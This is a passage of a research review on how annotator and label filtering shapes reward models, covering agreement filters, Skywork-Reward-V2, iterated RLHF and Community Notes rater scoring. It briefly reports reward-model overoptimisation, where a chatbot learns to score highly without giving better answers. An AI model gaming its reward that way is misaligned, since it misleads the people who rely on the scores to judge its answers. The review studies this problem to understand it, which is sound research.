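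Combining the two filters would not solve the problem that Fleisig and colleagues found. A spam annotator who always gives the most common answer could pass both, since they agree with many other annotators and are perfectly self-consistent, while a careful annotator who disagrees with the majority could be removed from the same project.

### What reward models learn from divided annotators

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators diverged on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They counted a comparison as diverging if its annotators favored different responses, unless every annotator chose a tie or a slight preference.

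The researchers then tested whether a reward model's scores could be used to identify comparisons that had divided people. A small difference between the two responses' scores should suggest a close call. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that the model's scores rank a randomly chosen comparison with substantial disagreement as more divisive than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

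| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than chance, even when trained on every annotator's label. A filter that looks for large score differences against the human label would therefore have trouble telling a minority opinion from a mistake. The last model in the table predicts an average score and a variance for each response and trains on the full spread of labels. It was about as accurate as the others and somewhat better at spotting disagreement, but still far from reliable.

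Developers have a reason to remove conflicting labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that when the team mixed pairs expressing opposite preferences, its reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. The team also reduced this problem by recording which kind of preference applied to each pair. This method keeps both sides of a disagreement in the data, but someone has to identify what the disagreement is about.

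A later analysis, *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), shows that the choice of annotators affects individual labels even without filtering. It uses MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In another 14.4%, one group declared a tie and the other did not. These comparisons are probably easier than average, so the groups may differ more on the whole dataset.

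Despite these conflicting labels, both groups' answers produced the same ranking of six chatbots. Jha estimates that with ten evenly spaced chatbots, there is an 86% chance that at least one would change place. A stable ranking of a few models is therefore weak evidence that a filter has done no harm. Three AI judges in the same study agreed with the crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts, so a filter based on agreement with such a judge might favor the crowd's answers. Jha expects reward models to inherit the differences between the groups but did not train any.

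### Which groups disagree with the majority

An agreement filter can disproportionately affect social groups whose members disagree with the majority more often. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured each annotator's kappa with the majority label in eight tasks covering hate speech, sentiment and emotion. They studied majority voting and did not filter out any annotators, but an agreement filter could use the same score.

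In several tasks, a large minority of annotators agreed poorly with the majority label. When judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 annotators in the sentiment task also had very low agreement. Some of them may have been careless, but the study cannot distinguish them from those who held a different view.

The sentiment data also recorded annotators' demographics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, while differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, but a low cutoff magnifies its effect. If scores were normally distributed with the reported averages and spreads, a cutoff that removed 10% of White annotators would remove about 15% of Black annotators. The gap itself is somewhat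 doubtful because the reported test implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators in the dataset.

Attention checks may also remove some groups more than others, even though they do not measure opinion. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) reviews survey research in which young, Black, male and less educated respondents failed more often, though it notes some contrary evidence. Many of these studies used volunteers from commercial panels. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom (2024) used a panel recruited at random from the German population. The text before a question contained a hidden instruction to click on a logo. Attention varied with age, gender and education, so they concluded that removing inattentive people would probably bias the sample. Attention also depended closely on the length of the text,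 and they recommend shortening questions rather than removing respondents. That would be hard to do for comparisons, where annotators may have to read two long responses.

Keeping inattentive people can also distort survey results about minority views. Blatte and Schaffner studied a large American survey after the polling company had removed people who rushed, skipped many questions or wrote nonsense. Between 4% and 6% of the remaining respondents still contradicted themselves, for instance by supporting both banning abortion entirely and always allowing it as a woman's choice. These people were more likely to say they belonged to small minority groups, so they could noticeably affect the results for those groups.

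A Pew Research Center analysis classed respondents as bogus if they showed any of four behaviors, including taking a survey several times and always approving of whatever the question asked about. According to Blatte and Schaffner, 84% of these respondents passed the usual attention checks. Always approving is a fixed pattern, like the spam that stood out in DICES-350. All of this evidence comes from surveys, and paid annotators who do the same work for months may behave differently.

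### Repeated filtering on real preference data

Fleisig et al. and Ghafouri et al. each filtered a finished dataset once. Their results show whom a first round of filtering might remove, but not what happens after a developer refits a model and rescores everyone. The 5% guideline also may not apply to repeated filtering. A developer who removed 4% of the remaining annotators in each of five rounds would lose about 18% of the pool, well above the level at which labels became less accurate in the single-pass tests.

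Studies of preference data usually test filtering in a single pass as well. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets, trained a language model directly on each cleaned version, and had a separate reward model score its answers. The method with the highest average score on all four datasets removed a comparison when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. An agreement filter can therefore improve a chatbot, as measured by a reward model.

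Reversing those labels instead of removing them worked worse every time, and on one safety dataset the average score fell from 8.5 to 3.2. On HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA had already filtered for agreement, eight of the 13 methods did worse than no further cleaning. The tests averaged scores over all answers, so they could not show whether a minority of users was worse off. Yeh and Li warn that cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

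*DT2IT-MRM*, by Zhang and colleagues, repeated the filtering and refitting on real preference data, and two iterations raised accuracy on image-related benchmarks. It only partly tests the annotator loop, because much of the starting data came from AI judgments and the process checked individual labels without scoring the people who gave them. The process also discarded few comparisons (the final dataset had 929,000 pairs, against 942,000 in the version without this cleaning), so its main effect was probably to correct labels. The researchers measured success by accuracy on benchmarks with fixed answers and did not report whether the changed labels were mistakes or minority opinions.

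## What changes when the reward model judges its own labels?

Public collections of comparisons now hold tens of millions of labels, far more than people could recheck, so some developers use a reward model to check them. The simplest rule is to keep a label if the model gives the annotator's choice a probability above 50%. The developer then trains the next model on the remaining labels. This filter works even on datasets that do not record who gave which label.

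### How an error survives

In an invented dataset of 1,000 comparisons, each comparison has a right answer and one label. The labels are correct 80% of the time, the reward model is correct 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the annotators'. The filter keeps the 740 labels that match the reward model's judgment. Both are right in 720 of these cases and both are wrong in 20, so filtering raises the share of correct labels from 80% to about 97%.

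On the 100 comparisons that the model gets wrong, the filter removed the 80 correct labels because they contradicted the model, and kept the 20 wrong labels that repeat its mistakes. A refitted model may still correct some of these errors, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt and can learn from the 720 correct labels elsewhere. That is less likely if the errors have a common cause, such as a bias toward long answers. If annotators share that bias, the filter will keep more than 20 wrong labels.

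The labels that contradict the model are also the ones that would change it most. Let p be the predicted probability of the annotator's choice and t the target that training sets for that probability, which is 1 for an ordinary label. Each training step then moves the score difference in proportion to t − p. For a label with p = 0.30, the developer has these options:

| Treatment of the label | Target t | Push toward the annotator's choice |
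|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 0.70 |
| Average it with the model's prediction | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Remove it | none | 0 |
| Reverse it | 0 | −0.30 |

A label that the model already predicts with p = 0.95 has a gradient weight of only 0.05. The filter therefore keeps many labels that would barely change the model and removes those that would change it most, for better or worse.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem confirmation bias. It arises in self-training, where a model labels data and then trains on its own labels, so it can relearn its mistakes with more confidence. Self-training can still work, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels. Partway through training, a model can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learns from, which is also why minimizing the trimmed loss can succeed. But this helps only if the wrong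 labels are exceptions, because a consistent bias among annotators is also a pattern, and the model may learn it as early as any other.

### Voting and similarity

One response to confirmation bias is to combine the judgments of several models, as Wang and colleagues did with their ten reward models. They checked these combined judgments against GPT-4 on separate validation data. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 comparisons where the models most strongly supported it, 54.4% of those where the models were nearly evenly split, and 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly opposed it.

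The team also sorted the training data by the strength of the vote and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Training on the two tenths with the least support made the models worse on the validation set, and models trained on the next two learned almost nothing. The researchers concluded that developers should reverse the most doubtful labels and soften the targets for those with close votes.

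This is good evidence that the vote finds many bad labels, but weaker evidence that it is free of confirmation bias, because all ten models trained on the same comparisons, only in different orders. Averaging cancels errors that depend on the order, but not biases in the data, which affect all ten models. GPT-4 is a more independent judge, though it may share some of their preferences. The team also ran only one vote, so the experiment does not show what would happen if new models trained on the corrected labels and voted again.

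*Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) selects comparisons by similarity instead of agreement. Its method, Filtered Reward Fine-Tuning, pauses a chatbot's training and has the chatbot answer the prompts in an existing dataset. It then keeps the comparisons whose responses resemble the chatbot's answers, fine-tunes the reward model on them and resumes the chatbot's training.

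The filter does not use the reward model's agreement with a label, so it avoids the most direct route to confirmation bias. An indirect route remains, because the reward model shapes the chatbot's behavior, which determines the comparisons the reward model receives next. Between the two rounds of the experiment, 51% to 71% of the selected prompts stayed the same, depending on the version of the filter.

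After two rounds with 2,000 comparisons each, the resulting chatbots won 53% to 59% of contests against a chatbot whose reward model had learned from 2,000 random comparisons. Against a chatbot whose reward model had learned from 75,000, a version that selected only responses people had rejected won 55%, while one that selected only preferred responses won 41%. This fits the idea that evidence against a chatbot's current behavior is especially useful. But against the weaker opponent, the rejected-only version did slightly worse than the preferred-only version (57% versus 59%). The experiment also used a small model, GPT-2 Medium, as the chatbot, and another language model judged the contests.

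### Skywork-Reward-V2

The AI company Skywork let models judge labels on a much larger scale. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, its researchers gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or responses written by language models. The team processed the comparisons in two stages and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months, at a rate that comes to roughly 100,000 labels. The stage had eight rounds, each with four steps:

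1. People checked a sample of comparisons against written guidelines. They could consult search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team called the results gold labels.
2. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models and chose the version that best predicted the gold labels.
3. For each gold comparison that this model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar ones from the unchecked pool. For those it got right, the number shrank as its confidence grew, from four at p = 0.6 to one at p = 0.9.
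4. Several language models labeled the retrieved comparisons by vote, after seeing similar examples that people had labeled.

An error that the gold labels expose therefore attracts new labels, which can correct it in the next round.

The second stage covered the remaining comparisons, about 39 million, without human annotators. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a label, even with a probability of 51%, the label needed no new judgment. If the reward model disagreed, the language models judged the comparison, again using examples labeled by people.

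The team trained a separate "gold" reward model only on labels that people had verified, to catch errors that a label and the original reward model shared. They kept a comparison only if the gold model also agreed with its label. About 5 million comparisons passed without any new labeling. The team also tried training on discarded comparisons with their labels reversed.

To test the second stage, the team had people judge random samples of the retained and reversed labels:

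| Filter | People agreed with retained labels | People agreed with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model combined | 86% | 92% |

With the best model alone, people rejected 22% of the labels the filter kept. Many of these are presumably errors that the label and the model shared, though some may reflect inconsistency among the people checking. Adding the gold model reduced the figure to 14%. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Combining the two older models, which came from the same series, gave no improvement over the better one alone (72% and 61%).

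### What people contributed

The researchers also repeated the filtering over the eight rounds of data without human guidance, using only a reward model and language-model judges. The table shows average scores on reward-model benchmarks.

| Data used for training | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
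| The same, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Without human guidance, the filter still beat unfiltered data by about 2 points, so the models' judgments were somewhat useful, but guidance raised the advantage to almost 7 points. Reversing the rejected labels added another 4 points with guidance and almost nothing without it, which makes sense if the unguided filter was often wrong about which labels to reject.

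It is unclear whether the reward model in the unguided version had benefited from human labels in earlier rounds. If it had, a loop with no human input might do worse than the scores in the table. Still, the scores rose slowly and leveled off, whereas a simple account of confirmation bias might predict a collapse.

The project's "human guidance" also included a lot of AI. In a separate test of one round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when they had a description of what to look for, written by language models, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and chatbots. The gold labels were therefore not fully independent of the models they were meant to check. But the tools probably did more than spread the chatbots' opinions, because looking up a fact brings in evidence that neither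 the annotator nor the reward model had.

### What a benchmark cannot show

The best Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 88.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding unfiltered data had barely improved performance, so selecting and correcting the labels accounts for much of the improvement.

These gains do not show whether the filter removed minority opinions along with mistakes, because most of the benchmarks measure only how often a model gives the higher score to the response marked as better. In the two-group example, filtering raised A's share of the contested labels from 58% to 90% but did not change which response ranked first, so the model's accuracy would have stayed the same whichever response the benchmark marked as better.

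The "Ties" category of a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, does test score differences. It includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and a model loses points if it strongly prefers one of them. The best Skywork model led the published comparison in the other five categories but scored 83.9% on this one, behind the leader's 90.6%. This is only a hint that the model exaggerates small differences, because a choice between equally correct answers is not the same as a dispute over values.

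The team's own tests with people have a related limit. Annotators followed a guideline for each comparison instead of giving their own preferences, which the team acknowledges may miss minority views. The researchers also prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those that annotators could not decide. People who follow the same guidelines can catch a model's factual mistakes but are less likely to notice that the guidelines favor one side of a dispute.

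Skywork's project also does not test annotator filtering. Every comparison that originally had a human label went into the first stage, so the second stage's automatic filter applied only to other labels. Skywork ran that filter once, with reward models from the first stage, and did not refit those models on the retained labels to filter again.

### Training a reward model on its own success

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a chatbot and a reward model to improve each other without new human labels. The reward model ranks the chatbot's responses, and the chatbot trains on the ranking. The method then assumes that the updated chatbot's response to a prompt is better than the old chatbot's, and trains the reward model on these pairs.

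When the reward model judges its own labels, training is close to pure self-confirmation. The new response counts as better because the chatbot was trained to score higher on the reward model, which then learns to prefer what it had already rewarded. A filter strengthens this effect by dropping pairs in which the current reward model rates the old response higher by more than one standard deviation of its scores. If the update made a response worse and the scores reflected that, the filter would remove the label, and the training step would not reverse it. Discarding a false label is sensible, but no outside judge checks the remaining pairs.

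The procedure nevertheless worked well in the researchers' tests. After two updates, the chatbot's adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. The reward model's average score on the original RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Another round of training improved both models further.

Almost all of the reward model's gain came from reasoning, where its score rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. It fell slightly on ordinary chat (99.4% to 98.2%), rose slightly on difficult chat and did not change on safety. This fits the conditions under which filtering can identify the correct labels, because reasoning problems usually have right answers. It may also be, as Shi and colleagues suggest, that the chatbot was stronger at reasoning to begin with and so supplied better training pairs.

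The team retrained the reward model from the same original version each time, which probably limited the buildup of errors. The team also stopped the loop if an updated chatbot won less than 60% of comparisons with its predecessor, but the current reward model judged those comparisons. The researchers warn that the models may deteriorate if the procedure continues indefinitely.

### How the trained chatbot changes the comparisons

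Even if the reward model never filters a label, it influences the next dataset through the chatbot it trains. Suppose a reward model has learned to favor refusing the pet question, and reinforcement learning has made the chatbot refuse every time. The next comparison offers two refusals, one perhaps more polite than the other. The three annotators who wanted a list of methods can no longer choose a response that contains one, and they may well agree with the other seven about which refusal is more polite.

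Their reliability scores would rise even though their opinions had not changed. In the two-group example, suppose the chatbot stopped producing most of the responses that group B prefers, and the contested share fell from 30% to 10%. The score of a careful member of group B would then rise from 0.66 to 0.82, passing the 0.70 threshold. A developer might take this to mean that the annotators had come to agree. This is an inference from the model of the loop, and the studies below do not test it.

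*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the part of the loop that runs through the chatbot. Overoptimization means a chatbot learns to get high scores from its reward model without giving better answers. To measure it, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained much smaller reward models on its labels. In each of four rounds, the latest chatbot answered 1,000 prompts, the large model labeled the pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new chatbot.

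In the first round, the large model's scores for the chatbot rose for a while and then fell sharply as the chatbot's answers moved far from those it had started with. Later rounds avoided this collapse, and the small reward models came closer to the large one. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the chatbot from its original version. Using only the latest comparisons worked less well. When training instead continued from the previous chatbot, severe overoptimization was hard to repair.

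These results are encouraging for repeated rounds of labeling, but they depend on the large model, which never changed and labeled new answers in every round. Nobody removed its labels for disagreeing with the small models. In annotator filtering, new labels come only from the people kept after the previous round. The reward model could then agree more closely with its judges each round, as in the experiment, while the judges became less representative. Keeping all the old comparisons might slow this, but Wolf and colleagues did not test a changing group of judges.

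### When more human selection makes a model worse

People can also take part in the loop by choosing which of a model's outputs go into its next training set, which researchers call curation. Earlier theoretical work found that when a single model trains on its own outputs, curation gradually aligns it with the curators' preferences. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) asked whether this holds when two models train on each other's outputs.

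In their framework, each model retrains every round on a mix of real data, unselected outputs and outputs chosen by people. These people choose among several outputs with probabilities that follow a version of the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers then work out how a little more curation changes each model once the system has settled.

One of their examples has a model that writes captions and a model that makes images. Two numbers describe each model, and the caption model's quality is its first number. More curation directly raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If the caption model trained alone, its quality would therefore rise by 1. But the image model responds to both changes, and the captions then respond to the images. After all these effects, the caption model's quality is

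1 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1) = −0.5,

so curation in a helpful direction has made it worse.

This example shows that the reversal is mathematically possible at a stable point, but not that real models would reach one. If the two models followed the paper's retraining rule with these numbers, any small disturbance would grow each round and move them away from it. A larger simulation in the paper gives better evidence for the reversal. More curation of one model improved both models when they influenced each other weakly, but when the influence was strong, more curation improved the curated model and harmed the other.

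The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, if every round includes enough real data, the system has only one stable point and the models reach it from any starting point. The annotator loop with a threshold has no unfiltered data to stabilize it, and it can end at either of two fixed points.

Zhang and colleagues study curators who select outputs, not the filtering of annotators. Nobody scores the curators or dismisses them for disagreeing, and their preferences stay the same throughout. The harm comes from interaction between models, whereas a self-confirming consensus can arise with just one. Both findings still show that a step that improves the data in one round can have a different effect once it affects later rounds.

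### How annotators may adapt

Annotators can also respond to a filter, especially if their pay depends on passing it. This is an inference from their incentives, and the studies in this section did not observe it. It extends the pressure that Munir and colleagues describe, in which paid annotators guess what the customer wants.

In the two-group example, a careful member of group B scores 0.66 and needs 0.70 to keep the job. If this person tries to give group A's answer on a share s of contested comparisons, and still slips 10% of the time, the score becomes 0.66 + 0.24s. Doing this on one contested comparison in six is enough to reach 0.70. If all 40 members of group B do so, the filter removes nobody, and the share of contested labels favoring A rises from 58% to 63%.

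A quota creates a stronger incentive, because the lowest scorers always lose their places, however high their scores. Members of group B would then be safest if they predicted A's answer every time. If they did, 90% of contested labels would favor A, the same as after removing the whole group, even though all 100 annotators would still be in the pool. A later recount could not recover group B's opinions, because nobody would have recorded them.

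Annotators can conform only if they can guess what the filter rewards. They might learn this from rejected work, bonuses or feedback on gold questions. Guessing is sometimes appropriate, because annotators who stand in for the developers are supposed to predict the developers' judgment.

An annotator who pastes each comparison into a chatbot and copies its choice may agree closely with a reward model trained on labels from similar chatbots. A filter based on agreement with that reward model could then favor this annotator over a careful colleague who judged the comparisons without a chatbot. This is an inference, and the effect would depend on how similar the chatbot's judgments are to the reward model's.

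The figures in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest that how accurate an annotator looks depends on what their labels are checked against. Language models working alone matched the gold labels on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones. People working without chatbots matched them on 81% and 76%. An annotator who copied a chatbot's answers would probably have looked worse than an honest colleague when checked against those gold labels. But the project's main reward model learned from language models' labels, so checking against that model could have made the copier look better.

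## What does Community Notes show about filtering raters?

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays the ones that people with different viewpoints find helpful. To choose these notes, X fits a statistical model to the ratings, removes raters whose ratings too often fail to match the outcome, and fits the model again. This is a filtering round on real ratings from a very large group of people, although the ratings do not train a reward model for a chatbot. X publishes the code and releases the ratings daily, so outsiders can study Community Notes far more closely than a laboratory's annotation project.

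### A model with viewpoints

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a general mean, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, both measured on one scale centered at zero. The product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The fitting procedure finds the division that best explains the ratings, without anyone labeling the ends of the scale, and researchers usually interpret this division as political ideology.

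The procedure minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the penalty weight as 0.15 for the mean, leniency and helpfulness but only 0.03 for the viewpoints. Explaining a note's support by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by helpfulness. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

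Suppose that the 60 members of group A have a viewpoint of +1 and the 40 members of group B have a viewpoint of −1. Nobody is especially lenient, and the general mean is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues obtained from X's full data. Everyone in A rates a partisan note helpful, and everyone in B rates it not helpful. For a second note, 60% of each group rate it helpful and the rest rate it not helpful. Both notes average 0.60. Without the penalties, the model gives the partisan note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.33, which is too low to publish. It gives the second note a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.43, which is high enough.

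A plain agreement filter would count all 40 of group B's ratings of the partisan note as errors. The viewpoint model predicts those ratings exactly, so they are not evidence of carelessness.

### The filter and the second fit

Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a documentation page in a version from 2024, defines a rater's score as

(s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of valid ratings, s is the number of those that matched the note's eventual status (Helpful or Not Helpful), and h is the number of extremely abusive notes that the rater marked as helpful. A rating is valid only if the rater gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the outcome was known, so copying a published result does not help.

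The second fit includes only people with at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66. Someone with 20 valid ratings therefore needs 14 matches. Approving one abusive note lowers the score as much as losing ten matches. The filter also excludes people whose own notes have done badly. Truong and colleagues describe the same two-thirds requirement in their study of the June 2025 code.

This score ignores the rater's viewpoint, but it still protects dissenters, because it counts only notes that have a status, and partisan notes seldom get one. The partisan note in the example has a helpfulness of 0.33, which is too low for Helpful and too high for Not Helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Not Helpful requires a value below −0.05. If a developer scored annotators only on comparisons where both groups agree, a careful member of group B in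 the earlier annotator example would score 0.90 instead of 0.66 and keep the job.

The Community Notes loop is also weaker than the annotator loop, where each round starts with only the people who passed the previous round's filter. According to X's *Open-source code* page, X reruns the scoring as often as possible on the latest data. The filter applies only to the second fit, so someone it excludes can still influence the first fit of the next run.

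A dissenter can still lose points on notes that do receive a status. For example, if both political sides like a note that contains a technical error, the few specialists who reject it lose points.

### Simulations with known answers

Nobody knows how helpful real notes truly are, so Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters with known characteristics, generated their ratings and ran X's code on those ratings. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed realistically across notes and raters.

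When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the code failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it generally failed to publish more than 40%, although the paper also gives a range of 30–40% for its simplest scenario. Other assumptions differed between the two tests, so the missing ratings may not explain the whole increase. In the simplest scenario, the published notes were on average almost as helpful as the notes that deserved publication, and the main problem was that good notes went unpublished.

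When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful or too one-sided, but polarization among the raters lowered this share. Large differences in leniency pushed the share of helpful notes that were suppressed above 80%. Both kinds of error became more common when people mostly rated notes from their own side, and less common when they mostly rated notes from the other side.

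The researchers then added dishonest raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. If about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, no helpful notes were published. A coordinated group of about 20% could suppress all the helpful notes on one side while leaving the other side's notes almost unaffected. Under less favorable assumptions about honest raters, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

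Community Notes shows that filters scoring raters by agreement with the consensus can fail in actual use if dishonest raters shift that consensus. X's filter removed nearly all the dishonest raters when they were few, but it stopped working once their share passed a critical level.

Truong and colleagues attribute the system's vulnerability to this breakdown, but results in their supplement cast doubt on that explanation. When they repeated the simulations with the filter turned off, the error rates hardly changed, which suggests that the filter neither caused most of the errors nor prevented them. In the coordinated case, most of the raters the filter removed were honest, even when it caught many of the dishonest ones.

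The simulations do not show whether the honest raters the filter removed shared an opinion. The simulated raters also follow the model's own assumptions, including that viewpoints fall on a single scale, and they do not change their behavior in response to the filter.

### Raters who learn to agree

Real raters may change their ratings. In September 2022, Twitter, now X, introduced a separate score called Rating Impact, which rises when a person's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after October 1, 2022.

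The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority-side raters' ratings that went to controversial subjects also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

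This is what we would expect if raters had begun to guess the consensus, as paid annotators might under an agreement filter. But X also relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about that time, and it made notes visible to all American users in October. Established raters shifted more than newcomers did, which is consistent with the new rule changing their behavior, but they had also experienced the other changes.

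The paper also includes a mathematical model in which each rating is a weighted average of the rater's own opinion and the outcome they expect. Under its assumptions, collecting more ratings does not remove the resulting bias in the helpfulness estimates. Moderate members of the minority can also end up on the majority's side of the estimated scale, so the minority looks smaller than it is.

### Weighting by stability

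Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are instead of how often they agree with the outcome. Their method fits the ordinary viewpoint model, then averages the squared differences between each person's actual and predicted ratings. It then refits the model, weighting each rater by one divided by that average. Someone whose ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.2 gets a weight of 25, and someone whose ratings differ by 0.4 gets 6.25.

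Laureti and colleagues' rule for filtering raters applies the same formula to each rater's distance from a common average. Here, residuals are measured from a prediction that already includes the rater's own leniency and viewpoint, so a rater who consistently holds a minority view can have small residuals and keep a large weight.

The researchers tested this on Community Notes ratings from July 2023 to June 2024 by predicting each following week's ratings. The average error was 5.7% lower than with the ordinary model, and the median error was 28% lower. The method therefore predicts typical ratings much better, but some large errors remain. Predicting ratings better does not establish that the system would choose better notes. Because the test used past ratings, it also could not show whether raters would stop conforming. The researchers refitted the model only once, though they say the procedure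 could be repeated.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, raise a serious objection to this kind of weighting. A partisan who approves every note from one side is very predictable, as is someone who marks everything as helpful, so both would get large weights without paying any attention to quality. A thoughtful rater whose opinions do not fit on one political scale would get a small weight. When Goyal and colleagues computed a closely related weight from real ratings, it rose sharply with the extremity of the rater's viewpoint. Stability therefore has the same weakness as self-consistency when used as a test for spam.

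### Weighting by sensitivity to quality

Their alternative, Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization (QS-MF), adds one number per rater to the model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n.

The new number ρ_u measures how strongly a person's ratings respond to a note's helpfulness. The ordinary model in effect assumes that it is 1 for everyone. To estimate it, the method subtracts the mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term from each rating. Call the remainder d. Then

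ρ_u = (A + λ) / (B + λ), or 0 if that is negative,

where A is the sum of d × i_n over the notes the person rated, B is the sum of i_n², and λ is a constant that pulls the estimate toward 1. A predictable partisan has little left after the subtraction, so ρ_u is low. The method then re-estimates each note's helpfulness, giving raters influence in proportion to ρ_u, and repeats both steps for five rounds. It removes nobody, and most changes are mild: the lowest 1% of raters had less than about half the usual influence, while the median rater's was almost unchanged.

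Goyal and colleagues used 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. QS-MF needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the ordinary model to reach the same accuracy, measured as closeness to each model's own later estimate. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a model could quickly converge on its own biased answer. In simulated attacks on real data, the scores of targeted notes moved 8–39% less under QS-MF than under the ordinary model.

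A simulation with known answers gives better evidence. With 30% bad raters, the error in the notes' estimated quality was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the ordinary model. With no bad raters, the difference was small (0.101 against 0.107). The bad raters were partisan, answered at random or always gave the same answer. The test did not include careful raters with a different idea of quality.

The method might still treat those people unfairly. Goyal and colleagues argue that the viewpoint term absorbs ideological dissent, and in their data ρ_u was almost unrelated to how extreme a person's viewpoint was. They add that an expert who spots a flaw will gain influence once later ratings support that judgment. But if later raters never notice the flaw, the expert loses influence. This method also has a feedback loop, because it judges ratings against an estimate of helpfulness that comes from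 those same ratings.

### From notes to comparisons

Developers could likewise account for an annotator's viewpoint before treating disagreement as error, but they have much less data per item. Notes in the QS-MF study averaged about 120 ratings each, and even the smallest samples in its accuracy test had ten. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per response and MultiPref has four per comparison, too few to estimate each item's quality and viewpoint separately. However, a reward model can share information between similar texts, which makes modeling several viewpoints more feasible than it would be from each item's ratings alone.

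The number of labels per person is less of an obstacle. Goyal and colleagues split each rater's history in half and estimated the rater's sensitivity to quality from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for those with at least 500. A full-time annotator could supply 500 labels, but a developer should be wary of judging someone on a few dozen.

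A single scale probably suits chatbot responses less well than political notes, because an annotator may side with one group about length and another about refusals. Disagreement that the scale misses becomes part of the residual, which lowers the annotator's weight under the stability method and may lower it under QS-MF.

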